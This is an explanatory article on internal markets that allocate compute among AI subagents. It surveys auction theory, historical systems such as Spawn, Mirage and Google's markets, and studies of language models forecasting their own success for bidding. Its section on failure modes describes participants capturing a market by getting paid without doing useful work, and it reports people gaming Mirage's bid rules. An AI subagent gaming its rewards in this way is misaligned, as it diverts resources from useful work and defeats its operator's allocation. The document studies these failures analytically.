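# Failure modes of internal markets that allocate compute among AI subagents

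## What an internal compute market is and how it can fail

An internal compute market allocates computing resources among the subagents of an AI system. Each subagent is an AI process with its own prompt, tools or policy. Subagents compete for the same processors, so the system needs a way to decide which one runs next. A central controller, called an orchestrator, can assign processor time directly. In an internal market, the operator instead gives each subagent a budget, usually in credits that have no use outside the system, and the subagents bid for what they need.

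Suppose three subagents compete for the next slice of processor time, which is worth 8 credits to a coder, 6 to a searcher and 3 to a checker. These values follow the definition in *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026), where a bidder's value is the reward it expects for its response minus the cost of producing that response. Each subagent submits one sealed bid, and the highest bid wins. What the winner pays depends on the auction format.

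In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid. If all three bid their values, the coder gets the slice, pays 6 and keeps a profit of 2. No other bid would earn it more. A bid of 7 changes neither the result nor the price, and a bid of 5 loses a slice worth 8 that the coder could have had for 6. A bid of 10 makes a difference only if a rival bids between 8 and 10, and then the coder pays more than the slice is worth. So a subagent never gains by bidding anything other than its true value, whatever the others bid. Vickrey (1961), in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, proposed this pricing rule to improve the allocation of resources, and economists often call the format a Vickrey auction.

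In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid. A coder that bids its full value of 8 wins but earns no profit, so it has a reason to bid less, which economists call shading. Suppose there are two bidders, each with a value equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the rival bids half its value. A bidder with value v that bids b (up to one half) wins with probability 2b, so its expected profit is (v − b) × 2b. This is largest at b = v/2, so the best reply to a rival that bids half its value is to do the same. For n such bidders, *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2016) gives the equilibrium bid as (n − 1)/n times the value. With three subagents that is two thirds, so the bids are 5.33, 4 and 2. The coder still wins, but pays 5.33 instead of 8.

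Shading does not harm the allocation if everyone shades by the same fraction, but the allocation can go wrong when bidders expect different things of one another. Roughgarden and colleagues repeat an example from Vickrey. Scaled up, it has a weaker bidder with values between 0 and 10 and a stronger bidder with values between 0 and 20. The weaker bidder faces stiffer competition, so it shades less than the stronger one would at the same value. In equilibrium, a weak bidder with a value of 9 bids about 5.5 and a strong bidder with a value of 13 bids about 5.2, so the weak bidder wins the slice. Welfare, the total value that an allocation produces net of costs, is then 9 when it could have been 13. The payment doesn't count toward welfare because it only moves credits between accounts.

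Subagents start to shade their bids once something optimises those bids for the bidder's own profit. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) attached a small trainable network to each language-model agent to optimise its bids for profit, and the networks learned to shade in the paper's first-price auctions. An operator can instead write the bidding rule, as in *Economy of Minds* by Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), a language-model market whose rules fix each subagent's bid when the subagent enters.

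The clearing price is the price at which the market allocates the resource, which is 6 under the second-price rule above and 5.33 under the first-price rule. Instead of running an auction, an operator can post a price and raise or lower it according to demand. At any posted price between 6 and 8, only one subagent (the coder) wants the slice, so supply matches demand and the operator has no reason to change the price. Such a price is called a fixed point, because a market that reaches it stays there. But a market may not reach a fixed point, and much of the trouble with internal markets comes from failing to do so.

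### What changes hands and where the credits come from

An internal market can sell processor time, cut into slices as above, or memory. In systems built on language models, it can sell tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes and by which providers bill for compute. It can also sell the right to act. Gemp and colleagues, for example, auction the current state of a task, such as a half-answered question with the evidence gathered so far. The winner works on it and sells the improved state to the next bidder. Unlike with a slice of processor time, what a subagent will pay therefore depends on what it expects a later subagent to pay.

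Credits enter the market through starting budgets and rewards for finished work. Trivedi and colleagues describe a few ways of paying the reward, such as basing it on a user's thumbs up or down, or having the platform release it from escrow once the response passes a set of tests. Credits leave through payments to the operator and, in some designs, through rent. Somebody has to choose each of these settings. If a budget is too small, a subagent with useful work to do can't buy the compute for it, and if rewards are based on the wrong measure, credits go to the wrong subagents.

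### The agoric proposal of 1988

The idea is much older than language models. In *Markets and Computation*, Miller and Drexler (1988) proposed agoric systems, named after the agora, the Greek marketplace. The participants are "objects", which range from small routines to large running databases. Encapsulation prevents objects from reading or tampering with each other's contents, and they interact only by sending messages. Programmers already used encapsulation to protect data. Miller and Drexler extended it to computing resources, so that each object pays for the resources it uses and can buy and sell processor time and memory.

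An internal market charges every process, including copies, for processor time. A round-robin scheduler instead gives each process an equal turn for free, so a process can get more time by copying itself. If one of ten processes spawns ten copies of itself, it and its copies get eleven of every twenty turns, and each other process's share drops from a tenth to a twentieth.

The case for markets comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among many people and that prices let them act on it without anyone collecting it all. Miller and Drexler apply this to software. They argue that knowledge of priorities and trade-offs is spread among thousands of programmers and their programs, and that no operating system with fixed general rules can take account of it. A price summarizes demand from the rest of the system in one number that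 a simple object can use. For example, an object should store a result rather than recompute it for each request if the rent on the memory is less than the rate of requests times the cost of recomputing. When memory becomes scarce, its price rises, and objects throughout the system discard their less valuable stored results without any central instruction.

*MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) makes the same argument with a small model of two AI agents, one cheap and one strong. For illustration, suppose a finished task is worth 10. The cheap agent costs 1 and succeeds half the time, while the strong agent costs 3 and succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the other. After costs, always using the strong agent yields 5 on average, always using the cheap one yields 4, and running both in parallel yields 5. If each agent knows before bidding whether it can do a task, the cheap agent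 takes the tasks it can do, the strong agent takes those only it can do, and neither attempts tasks that both would fail. The average then rises to 7.3. The entire gain depends on the strong assumption that the agents know their own abilities.

A companion paper, *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management* (Drexler and Miller, 1988), describes the mechanisms. It begins with the problem of auctioning processor time to programs. In an ordinary auction with rising open bids, a process would have to be running to bid for the processor time it needs to run. Sealed bids avoid this, but a process whose bid is below the market price stays asleep and cannot detect that it needs to bid more.

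Drexler and Miller's solution lets waiting bids rise automatically. A process places a starting bid on one of several "escalators", each of which raises bids at its own rate. A bid that starts at b₀ on an escalator with rate R reaches b₀ + Rt after time t. At the start of each time slice, the auction house runs the highest bidder and charges it the second-highest bid. Drexler and Miller preferred this second-price rule because it rewards a good estimate of what the time is worth, whereas a first-price auction rewards guesswork about rival bids, which they thought served no useful purpose.

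If the price of a slice holds steady at P, a process that always re-enters with a bid of zero and raises it at rate R gets roughly R/P of the processor. At a price of 10 and a rate of 2, it waits about five slices for each turn, so it gets a fifth. The choice of escalator therefore acts as a kind of priority. When prices fluctuate, processes on slow escalators tend to win when prices are low and pay less than the average price, while those on fast escalators pay more to run sooner. If every process enters at zero on the fastest escalator, they take turns, as they would under a round-robin scheduler.

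Capping starting bids guards against starvation, in which a process never runs. Once a bid on the fastest escalator has climbed past the cap, no new bid can overtake it and only a finite number of older bids are ahead of it, so its process eventually runs. This guarantee fails if the process's account cannot cover the risen bid. The auction house then takes the process off the escalator and enters its remaining balance as a fixed bid, which may stay below the market price permanently. Escalation also makes bids less informative, because a bid that has climbed for a long time reflects the wait as much as the value of the work.

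The money comes from the user. A program that requests a service gives the program doing the work access to an expense account. That program charges its costs to the account and passes the same access on to any helpers. Landlords auction memory space, and objects pay rent from the fees they earn. An object that cannot pay loses its space. Objects that matter but seldom run, such as one Drexler and Miller imagine holding plans for the next asteroid impact, charge their clients a retainer.

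Miller and Drexler did not want a market for everything. Following the economist Ronald Coase, who asked in 1937 why firms exist if markets work so well, they noted that accounting and negotiation use resources, and that for small enough transactions this overhead exceeds the benefit. They expected "islands of central direction in a sea of trade". Researchers at Xerox PARC soon built Spawn, a working computational market that sold idle time on networked workstations.

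### Internal markets and open marketplaces

The agoric papers address open systems spread over many machines, whose different owners do not fully trust each other, whereas an internal market has one operator. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) classifies economies of AI agents by origin (intentional or emergent) and by permeability (how far the agent economy and the human economy can affect each other). In these terms, an internal market is intentional and nearly impermeable. It is never completely sealed, because its tasks come from outside and its compute costs real money.

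*Markets and Computation* notes that when the user owns the machines and all the programs, payments merely circulate, with some overhead, and provide information for coordinating the work. A subagent that accumulates credits does not make its operator richer. The operator gains only to the extent that the flow of credits directs compute toward useful work.

It also changes how failures can be handled, because the operator can set and refill budgets, copy subagents, read their logs and halt trading. Some theoretical guarantees for chains of auctions assume that every agent has an exact clone, so that the two highest bids are equal and the price equals the full value. Gemp and colleagues object that no independent owner would clone its own agent, because competition from the clone would wipe out its profit, and that agents with no expected profit would stay out of the market. These objections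 matter little for an operator whose subagents cannot leave, since it can make as many copies as it is willing to pay for.

Fradkin and Krishnan raise a more basic doubt themselves. If the operator can observe its models directly, including by reading their logs, a market has little private information left to reveal. They reply that even a fully known model's chance of success and token use on a particular task are hard to predict. That seems right, but the market is useful only if a subagent's bid contains information about the task that the operator's records do not.

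Evidence from open marketplaces therefore transfers only in part. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated five firms run by language models that sold the same good for 365 days, and found that price competition could drive firms into bankruptcy. It also tested a market in which one seller can appear under many false identities. An operator that creates every subagent can rule out false identities from the start and can rescue a bankrupt subagent with a line of code, provided it notices in time. Tomašev and colleagues warn that autonomous systems can make thousands of decisions in an instant, too fast for a person to supervise, so the power to halt trading helps little unless the halt is automatic. Findings about bidding rules, delays and learning should transfer better, because they depend on how the bidders adjust and hardly at all on who owns them.

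### Four kinds of failure

An internal market can settle on a poor allocation, in which prices hold steady and every auction clears but the wrong subagent keeps winning, like the bidder with a value of 9 that beat one with a value of 13. This failure is hard to see in the price record, so an operator has to compare what the winners produced with what the losers would have produced. The loss from shading has a theoretical limit. In a single first-price auction, equilibrium welfare is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible, and Trivedi and colleagues cite a higher floor of about 86.5% for bidders whose values are independent. The losses in their simulations, which drew on data about real models, were often much smaller than these floors allow. However, the floors assume that every bidder is already making its best reply to the others.

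A market may never settle on a price. In the example with three subagents, the operator might raise the posted price by 4 whenever more than one subagent wants the slice and cut it by 4 whenever none does. If the price starts at 5, the coder and the searcher both want the slice, so the price rises to 9. Nobody wants it at 9, so the price falls back to 5. The price keeps alternating between 5 and 9 without any outside disturbance, and always skips the range from 6 to 8, where it could have settled. *Machine Spirits* (2026), a study of simulated asset markets with 15 different language models as traders, likewise reports highly variable prices in mixed markets without any external shock. Such an internal market wastes compute in some rounds and leaves it idle in others, even if the average price looks sensible.

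Collapse is more abrupt. Prices fall to zero, bidders run out of credits, or trade stops. Gemp and colleagues produced a collapse by leaving only one possible buyer at some steps of a task. With no rival, that buyer could win with a bid near zero, so the subagents that had done the earlier work could no longer cover their costs. The best-known case from finance is the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading contributed to a sudden plunge in American share prices. A collapse is easy to detect but hard to deal with, because it happens quickly and one bankruptcy can remove the customer another subagent depended on.

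Finally, some participants can capture the market by finding ways to get paid, or to avoid paying, without doing useful work, so that credits and compute flow to them. Drexler and Miller recognized this danger early and insisted that all resources be paid for, to keep parasitic programs from evolving. They also found a loophole in the simplest scheme for sharing retainers. Suppose a tenant splits its rent of 30 equally among three clients, who pay 10 each. If two of them go through a middleman, the tenant counts only two clients and charges each 15. The pair behind the middleman then pay 7.50 each and the honest client pays 15, although nobody has broken a rule. Capture can also cause a collapse, because once one subagent holds most of the credits, the others cannot bid against it and it can win with almost any offer.

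## Price behaviour in early computational markets

The earliest measurements of prices in a working compute market come from Xerox PARC's Spawn system. *Spawn* (Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues, 1992) reports tests on up to twelve real machines and simulations of up to 64. The buyers in these experiments were programs running Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate a quantity by averaging many independent random trials and so split easily into subtasks.

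### How Spawn sold processor time

In Spawn, each idle workstation ran its own sealed-bid second-price auction for its next slice of time, usually 60 seconds long in the tests on real machines. The auction chose the winner just before the current slice ended, and a bidder without rivals paid nothing. To keep its subtasks from bidding up the price against each other, a program could declare them "friendly", and the auction then did not treat them as competitors. A running task could keep its machine by paying the going price. If it could not pay, Spawn ended it, and the program had to handle the lost work.

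The user's top-level task received a steady income and divided it among its subtasks, which in turn funded their own subtasks, forming a tree. A task could hold some money back but could not create or destroy any. Tasks at the ends of the tree used their share to bid for more machines, so a program spread to more machines when prices were low and shrank to fewer when they rose. A parent task only had to divide money according to its children's relative importance, without using the current price of machine time.

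Running the Spawn market used some of the computing capacity it allocated. With 60-second slices, a program under Spawn completed about 90% of the trials that the same machines could have completed running independent copies without it. The overhead fell from 10.3% to 7.6% with 120-second slices. Waldspurger and colleagues attributed most of it to extensive logging and a single shared file server, which a later system could improve on.

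Prices settled quickly. In one test, three programs received a combined $0.06 per second in Spawn's internal currency and competed for six machines, each of which could reach all the others. If the machines take in money as fast as the programs receive it, the average price must be $0.01 per second for each machine. The measured mean was $0.0098, with a standard deviation of about 13%. In another test, the price had settled at $0.0033 with two equally funded programs when a third arrived with twice the income of either. This doubled the programs' combined income, and the price doubled to $0.0067 within a few auction cycles.

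Each task bid all its available money on the auction due to finish soonest. When bidders spend whatever they receive, simple arithmetic determines the average price, so the mean is less impressive than it looks. The price also fluctuated little around the mean and adjusted very quickly, which is more informative.

Spawn also gave programs machine time roughly in proportion to their funding. In a simulation of 64 machines, programs funded in the ratio 3:2:1 received time in the ratio 2.95:1.77:1. With 36 machines and funding of 10:5:1, the ratio was 12.1:4.7:1. On the real six-machine network, a latecomer with 70% of the income received about 60% of the machine time. These shares are close enough to the funding shares for funding to work as a kind of priority.

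### Price gaps and swings in Spawn

How steady prices were depended on how well the machines were connected. In larger networks, each machine exchanged information with only four neighbours. Tasks near the top of the funding tree had more money than their descendants, and rich tasks tended to start near each other. When parent tasks funded all their children equally, some neighbourhoods became expensive while others stayed cheap, and tasks in the expensive ones had no information about cheaper machines further away. The price gaps disappeared once parents funded only the children on the cheapest machines. Waldspurger and colleagues thought that spreading information more widely might be a more elegant solution.

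Balancing also slowed as the network grew. The measure of balance was how similar the machines' total earnings were, since equal machines should earn about the same in the long run.

| Machines (simulated) | Time slices elapsed | Remaining spread in earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 25 | about 13% of the average |
| 36 | 30 | about 18% |
| 64 | 50 | about 25% |

The largest network had twice as much time as the smallest but still ended with nearly twice the imbalance. The figures make the market look somewhat better than it was because they are cumulative, and prices could be badly misaligned at any given moment even while total earnings evened out.

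A single auction, repeated many times, was much less steady than the network. Waldspurger and colleagues gave three tasks incomes of $1, $2 and $3 per auction. The price averaged $6, as it should, but kept swinging between $3 and $8. A few rounds in which each task bids its whole balance show why. The opening bids are $1, $2 and $3, so the richest task wins, pays the second-highest bid of $2 and keeps $1. After the next round of income, the bids are $2, $4 and $4, and the price is $4. If the middle task wins the tie, the next bids are $3, $2 and $7, and the price drops to $3. Demand has not changed, but the price moves because losing tasks save up while winners run down their balances. The tie-breaking rule also affected the size of the swings.

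Waldspurger and colleagues proposed dropping the repeated auction and dividing processor time among tasks in proportion to their income. Tasks with incomes of 1, 2 and 3 would get a sixth, a third and a half of the time, at a stable price. This gives up the sealed bid and any information it carried beyond the task's income, but that loss mattered little in Spawn's experiments.

"Spawn: A Distributed Computational Economy" leaves two problems open. Spawn had reasonable safeguards against ordinary errors but no real protection against users who forged currency or programs designed to cheat. The paper also doubts that the record of human markets is good evidence that computational markets will be stable. People differ greatly in their opinions and in how they make decisions, which may steady their markets, whereas programs may be more alike and can decide orders of magnitude faster. The Xerox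 group that built Spawn had already found in theoretical work that such systems can oscillate or become chaotic.

The timing of trades also mattered in a later internet market, described in *The POPCORN Market* (Regev and Nisan, 1998), where programs bought processor time from computers whose owners had opened a web page. In simulations where buyers and sellers bid their true values, the standard deviation of the price was about 15% of its average when the market collected offers and cleared them together at fixed intervals. It was 33% when the market matched each buyer and seller as soon as their offers met. Clearing in batches also captured about 96% of the gains available to a planner who knew all the orders in advance. Instant matching did worse because it often paired a buyer with an expensive seller shortly before a cheaper one arrived.

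A few simple bidders can keep the price steady if information reaches them quickly. Neither set of experiments gives much evidence about bidders that learn to exploit the rules. Spawn's tasks followed fixed funding and bidding strategies. Regev and Nisan left a proper study of strategic bidding for later, although their early trials with shaded bids gave similar results in the batch market.

### Mirage and its users

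People soon began to bid strategically in computational markets. In December 2004, Intel's research laboratory in Berkeley began to auction time on a testbed of 148 wireless sensors through a system called Mirage. *Addressing Strategic Behavior in a Deployed Microeconomic Resource Allocator* (Ng, Buonadonna and colleagues, 2005) covers four months of these auctions, during which 11 research projects submitted 322 bids and obtained 312,148 sensor-hours.

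In Mirage, users bid for bundles, such as any 32 sensors for 8 hours within the next two days. Every hour, Mirage ranked the bids by credits offered per sensor-hour and fitted them into the free slots in that order. Winners paid their own bids. Mirage then shared the proceeds among all accounts and taxed savings above a set level, so that users who stayed away at busy times gained credits but could not hoard them forever.

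In Mirage, a market for sensor time, the median price rose exponentially in the days before conference deadlines, and bids per sensor-hour ranged over more than four orders of magnitude. A scheduler that treated all requests alike would not have accounted for these differences. But the designers could not measure how much better Mirage did than a simpler scheduler, because a different system would have attracted different requests.

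The deadlines also prompted the most damaging bidding strategies. At first, users could see each other's bids, and some offered only 1 or 2 credits when they saw no competition. In theory they would raise their bids if a rival appeared, but people bid once and perhaps revised the bid once, so an auction could close with bids well below what users were willing to pay.

A more serious weakness came from the booking window, which extended 72 hours ahead. When the window was full, one new hour opened at the far end every hour. A user who wanted 32 hours had to wait for 32 of them to accumulate, but a user who wanted 2 hours could take them as soon as two appeared, however low the bid. Users noticed and asked for shorter and shorter blocks, until the winning bids near one deadline were for only 2 hours. Mirage's operators then hid the bids and extended the window to 104 hours, but required every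 booking to start within the first 72, so that long and short requests could compete for the same starting time.

Users found another exploit within days. One user had bid 1,590 credits for all 97 sensors of one type for 32 hours, or about 0.51 credits per sensor-hour. A second user wanted the same sensors for 4 hours and split the request into three bids. The main bid offered 130 credits for 40 sensors, or 0.81 per sensor-hour, so Mirage placed it first. That left too few sensors for the first user's bid, and the second user won the remaining 57 with bids of 5 credits for 24 sensors and 1 credit for 33. The second user got all 97 sensors for 136 credits, or about 0.35 per sensor-hour, which was below the first user's rate.

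To game Mirage within the rules, a user only had to know how it ranked bids and guess that everyone else wanted the full set before the deadline. Ng and colleagues considered limiting each user to one outstanding bid and replacing the ranking rule with a slower optimisation, but they did not expect either change to make honest bidding the best policy in every case.

A second-price rule would not have ensured honest bidding, because its guarantee covers only one slice in one auction. The known extension to bundles that keeps this guarantee and also finds the best allocation requires computations that quickly become impractical. When auctions repeat, even the highest bidder may do better to wait for a later one with weaker rivals. Subagents that bid for compute many times an hour and need several resources at once face much the same problems as Mirage's users.

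### Why few systems adopted markets

Mirage's sister system, Bellagio, sold extra processor time on PlanetLab, a worldwide research network, and received only 23 bids before it closed in the summer of 2005. AuYoung, Buonadonna and colleagues (2008), in *Two Auction-Based Resource Allocation Environments*, explain that PlanetLab's users already received a free share of every machine. Bellagio could double or triple a user's share of processor time, but many experiments were short of memory or disk bandwidth. It also held auctions only every four hours. Even in Mirage, which held them hourly, about 10% of bids were for resources needed in less than an hour. In an earlier report on both systems, *Practical Market-Based Resource Allocation* (2007), AuYoung, Chun and colleagues therefore added a "buy-it-now" option that sold resources immediately at a higher price.

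Some of the same researchers had examined the wider problem in *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems*, a 2005 operating systems workshop paper by Shneidman, Ng and colleagues. They were hopeful about markets but thought the main obstacles lay outside the auction rules. A community must first agree on what its market is for, such as producing the most value or favouring small projects, and systems researchers had no such agreement. Users also had to predict how much memory and processor time a job would need and then put a value on it, and they found both hard. Earlier markets had often run on artificially generated contention, so they offered little evidence about real users.

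Internal currencies created their own problems. Heavy users can run out of credits, and hoarding leaves fewer credits for everyone else. If every new user receives starting credits, prices inflate. Shneidman and colleagues suggested real money as a possible solution, but it makes little sense for subagents with a single operator.

In the 1960s, researchers wrote several papers on pricing computer time, but interest soon faded because the schemes were complicated and most of the machines had cooperative users and one controlling organisation. An internal market for AI subagents is in much the same position. Subagents don't find bidding tedious and can submit a bid every second, which removes some of the old obstacles, but they still have to forecast how many tokens a task will take and what the result is worth.

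### Google's internal markets

*Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely, Winget and colleagues, 2009) describes six experimental auctions in which Google's engineering teams used budget dollars to trade long-term rights to processors, memory and disk. There were around 100 bidders and 100 kinds of resource. Each team stated which bundles of resources it would accept and the most it would pay. Software then repeatedly raised the price of every resource for which demand exceeded supply, until no shortage remained. All winners paid the same price per unit for a given resource.

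This auction must end if every team only buys or only sells, because each buyer drops out at some price. A team that sells in one cluster to buy in another may never drop out, since its income rises along with its costs. Stokely and colleagues found small examples in which the auction never ends, but considered these examples contrived and unlikely in practice.

The auctions shifted work from crowded clusters to lightly used ones. Most bids were for capacity in lightly used clusters, and most offers to sell came from crowded ones. Some large teams sold expensive capacity and moved, while others paid a large premium to stay, presumably because the engineering time needed to move would have cost more. Google had encouraged the shift by setting higher starting prices in busy clusters, so it was not due to bidding alone.

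Over the last three auctions, the median gap between a winner's bid and the final price fell from 0.92% to 0.25% and then to 0.09%. Teams had become better at predicting prices, helped by the provisional prices that the trading site displayed during bidding. However, a bid just above the expected price reveals almost nothing about how much the team values the resource, and revealing that value is the usual reason for holding an auction. The average gap was more erratic than the median. Some sellers named very low prices because they trusted competition to produce a fair one, and some buyers in the earlier auctions bid arbitrarily little in the hope that nobody else wanted the capacity. As price differences between resources grew, teams also found more opportunities to profit from one auction to the next, and Google tightened its budgeting process to discourage hoarding.

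Google now runs a much larger and faster market, described in *Quota Marketplace* (Sivan, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2026). It allocates several hundred thousand chips for training AI models and recalculates prices about once a minute. Teams receive credits, and Google's automated bidder turns their balances and job queues into bids. Each bid is a total to spend, and the team gets as many chips as that total buys, up to the number it needs. Suppose three teams bid 30, 20 and 10 credits for 100 chips. If each could use all 100, the price is 0.6 credits per chip and they receive 50, 33 and 17 chips. If the first team needs only 20, the price falls to 0.375 and the other two receive 53 and 27. When no team gets all the chips it needs, this amounts to the proportional sharing that Waldspurger and colleagues had recommended in place of Spawn's auctions.

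Thin markets were still a problem at this scale. Sivan and colleagues first considered a separate market for each type of chip at each site, but supply was so fragmented that prices became highly volatile. They instead pooled the sites into one market per chip type. Prices are now steadier, but in about 10% of cases a team wins chips and then finds congestion at the site where it needs them.

To keep bids from jumping whenever income arrives or charges go through, a team may bid only what it could keep paying for 120 minutes. This rule limits the saving and spending that made the price swing in Spawn's single auction, but it also prevents a team from spending its whole balance on a short, urgent job.

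The market kept 93% of its chips occupied, against 75% in a conventional pool of similar size with the same type of chip. However, the two pools did not necessarily run the same work, and administrators typically revised the conventional pool's fixed allocations only every three to six months. An orchestrator that reassigned chips every minute would be harder to beat. The bidders were also easier to manage than Mirage's users. Teams can set spending limits and priorities, but most keep the default settings, so Google wrote most of the bidding behaviour its market has to handle.

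## Bids that carry wrong or incomplete information

An auction can only use the information in its bids. Google's automated bidder reads each team's balance and job queue directly, but a subagent has to predict how a task will go. If the prediction is wrong, a correctly run auction still picks the wrong winner. Accurate bids can also be incomplete. A bid for processor time doesn't cover the memory the subagent also needs, and an ordinary bid doesn't reflect effects on other subagents.

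### Subagents that misjudge their own ability

Fradkin and Krishnan tested whether language models can forecast their own performance well enough to bid. In April 2026 they gave six models 93 tasks from SWE-bench Lite. Each task is a real bug report from an open-source Python project, with tests that show whether a fix works. Before attempting a task, each model read the report and estimated its chance of solving the task in one try and how many tokens it would use.

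| Model | Stated success | Actual success | Tokens forecast | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 18,333 | 53,085 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 2,647 | 3,970 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 2,595 | 28,276 |

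The six models were about equally good at the tasks, but their confidence varied by more than 30 percentage points. Only the two Claude models forecast individual tasks better than a constant forecast of the average success rate. All six underestimated their token use, GPT-5.2-pro by a factor of 1.5 and Gemini by a factor of 31. The prompt did not describe the interactive environment the models would later work in, which may explain part of the token error.

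Fradkin and Krishnan then turned the forecasts into bids for a procurement auction, in which subagents sell their work and the lowest price wins. The seller receives its payment only if it succeeds. It bears the token cost either way and pays a $2 penalty if it fails. With success chance p, token cost c and penalty F, a payment of b breaks even when p × b = c + F(1 − p), so the break-even bid is

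b = [c + F(1 − p)] / p.

For a task that costs $0.10 in tokens, a seller that estimates its chance of success at 93% bids 0.24/0.93, or about $0.26. If its true chance is 80%, it should have bid 0.50/0.80, or about $0.63. The overconfident seller therefore undercuts both an equally able seller with an accurate estimate and a better one, since an accurate seller with a 90% chance would bid $0.33. If the overconfident seller is paid its bid, it loses about $0.29 per task on average.

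Errors in estimating token use matter less in this example because the penalty is large. If the accurate seller expected the task to cost $0.01 instead of $0.10, its bid would fall only from $0.63 to $0.51.

Underconfidence also reduces a model's earnings. In the simulation, each model faced a maximum price drawn at random between $0 and $1. At a token cost of $0.10, a model has to estimate its chance of success at 70% or more to bid $1 or less. GPT-5.2's estimates were usually lower than that, and it won only 5.4% of its auctions, while Gemini won 84.6% with the same actual success rate. GPT-5.2 earned $0.006 per task but would have earned $0.385 if it had known exactly which tasks it could solve. Gemini earned $0.303 and would have earned $0.391 with full information.

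Overconfidence could still be harmful despite Gemini's high profit. Each simulated auction had only one bidder, so Gemini could not take tasks from a better-suited rival.

### The winner's curse

Choosing the lowest of several bids makes errors worse, because that bid is more likely than the others to come from a seller that has overestimated its chance of success, even if sellers are right on average. Suppose copies of a subagent each have an 80% chance of success, and their estimates are off by anything up to 10 points in either direction. The more optimistic of two copies overestimates its chance by 3.3 points on average, and the most optimistic of nine by 8 points. At an estimate of 88%, the break-even bid in the example above is $0.39 instead of $0.63.

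Economists call this the winner's curse. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, credits the idea to Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three oil company engineers who in 1971 tried to explain the poor returns on drilling rights bought at auction. They hypothesized that winners tend to have overvalued the prize, and the mathematical model in *On Competitive Bidding* supported this. Thaler distinguishes winners that lose money from winners that earn less than they expected. Gemini's result resembles the second, milder case, since its forecasts implied a profit of $0.353 per task and it earned $0.303. But Gemini had no rival bidders, so the shortfall came from its general overconfidence.

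People find the winner's curse hard to avoid. In one experiment that Thaler describes, students bid for jars worth $8. Their average estimate of the value was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01. In another, groups of three to five bidders earned about 65% of the profit that theory predicts, while groups of six or seven lost $0.88 per auction when they should have gained $4.68. The larger groups bid more aggressively, although more rivals called for more caution, so an operator that adds bidders to get better prices could make the problem worse. Construction managers, who regularly bid for contracts, did no better than students in a laboratory version.

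Language models also show the winner's curse. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, ran five models through standard laboratory auctions. GPT-5-mini deviated from the theoretical benchmark by about 0.1% in first-price auctions where each bidder knew its own value for the item, and by about 30% when the item was worth the same unknown amount to every bidder and each saw only a noisy estimate of it.

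The winner's curse strictly applies only when the task has the same underlying value for every bidder. Copies of one model come close to this, because they have nearly the same chance of solving a given task. When different models bid, a low bid may come from real ability or from a mistaken estimate, and the operator cannot tell which from the bid alone.

### Correcting forecasts with past results

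One possible repair is to show each model its own record. Fradkin and Krishnan added a short card to the prompt with the model's success rate on the other tasks, its average stated confidence and its usual token error. The average stated chance of success rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the true rate of 79.0%. But the forecasts were still slightly worse than predicting the average success rate for every task, and average auction profit fell from $0.085 to $0.082 per task. The gap to the full-information profit barely changed, from $0.24 to $0.23.

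The card mostly corrected the general level of confidence, but the operator of an auction also needs to know which tasks a subagent can do. A model that succeeds on 80% of tasks and always states an 80% chance of success is perfectly calibrated, since its stated chances match its results, yet its bids add no information to the operator's existing records.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested how well AI agents predict their own success on 100 harder coding tasks. Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts before any attempt gave an average 99% chance of success, but it succeeded 22% of the time. When a task that an agent solved was paired with one that it failed, the solved task had the higher forecast in only 53% to 64% of pairs across the three models tested, compared with 50% for random guessing. A simple rescaling almost eliminated the calibration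 error in GPT-5.2-Codex's later reviews of finished work. But rescaling keeps the tasks in the same order, so it cannot help an auction pick out the tasks that the agent can do.

More capable models may not fix inaccurate bids by themselves. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports that agents still overestimated their scores on average in October 2026, and that extra reasoning made almost no difference, though more information about the task helped. Training on task outcomes looks more promising. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports that it can turn a weak agent's confidence into a reliable early signal of success or failure.

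Token use is also hard to forecast because it varies randomly between runs. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the correlation between models' forecasts and their actual use was at most 0.39, and that all the models underestimated their use. When the same model ran the same task four times, the most expensive run typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and in extreme cases the difference was 30-fold. This variation limits how accurately a model can forecast a single run, even if it can estimate its average use well.

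The operator can forecast better once work has begun. In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained a forecaster on records of past runs. Its average error was 2.2% higher than that of the best competing method in each test before a task started, but 27.8% lower after the agent had made some model calls. This suggests selling compute in instalments, with a new forecast before each one. But the subagent already at work then has an advantage, because a rival would have to start from scratch.

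A subagent can make a good forecast and still submit a bad bid. In *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026), small reasoning models lost value when they bid, and most of the loss came after they had worked out what the best option was worth. An operator can avoid this by having ordinary code compute the bid from the forecast, as Fradkin and Krishnan did in their simulation.

They also ran a live market on 50 of the tasks. Each of the six models submitted an asking price and a chance of success p, and the operator scored the bids as

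p × (90 − asking price) − (1 − p) × penalty − expected cost,

where 90 credits is the value of a finished task. The task went to the highest positive score, and if that model failed, a different one could make a second attempt. The market solved 29 tasks, while GPT-5.2 alone solved 24 in the same environment with the same number of attempts. The difference was not statistically significant, and the market used a third more tokens.

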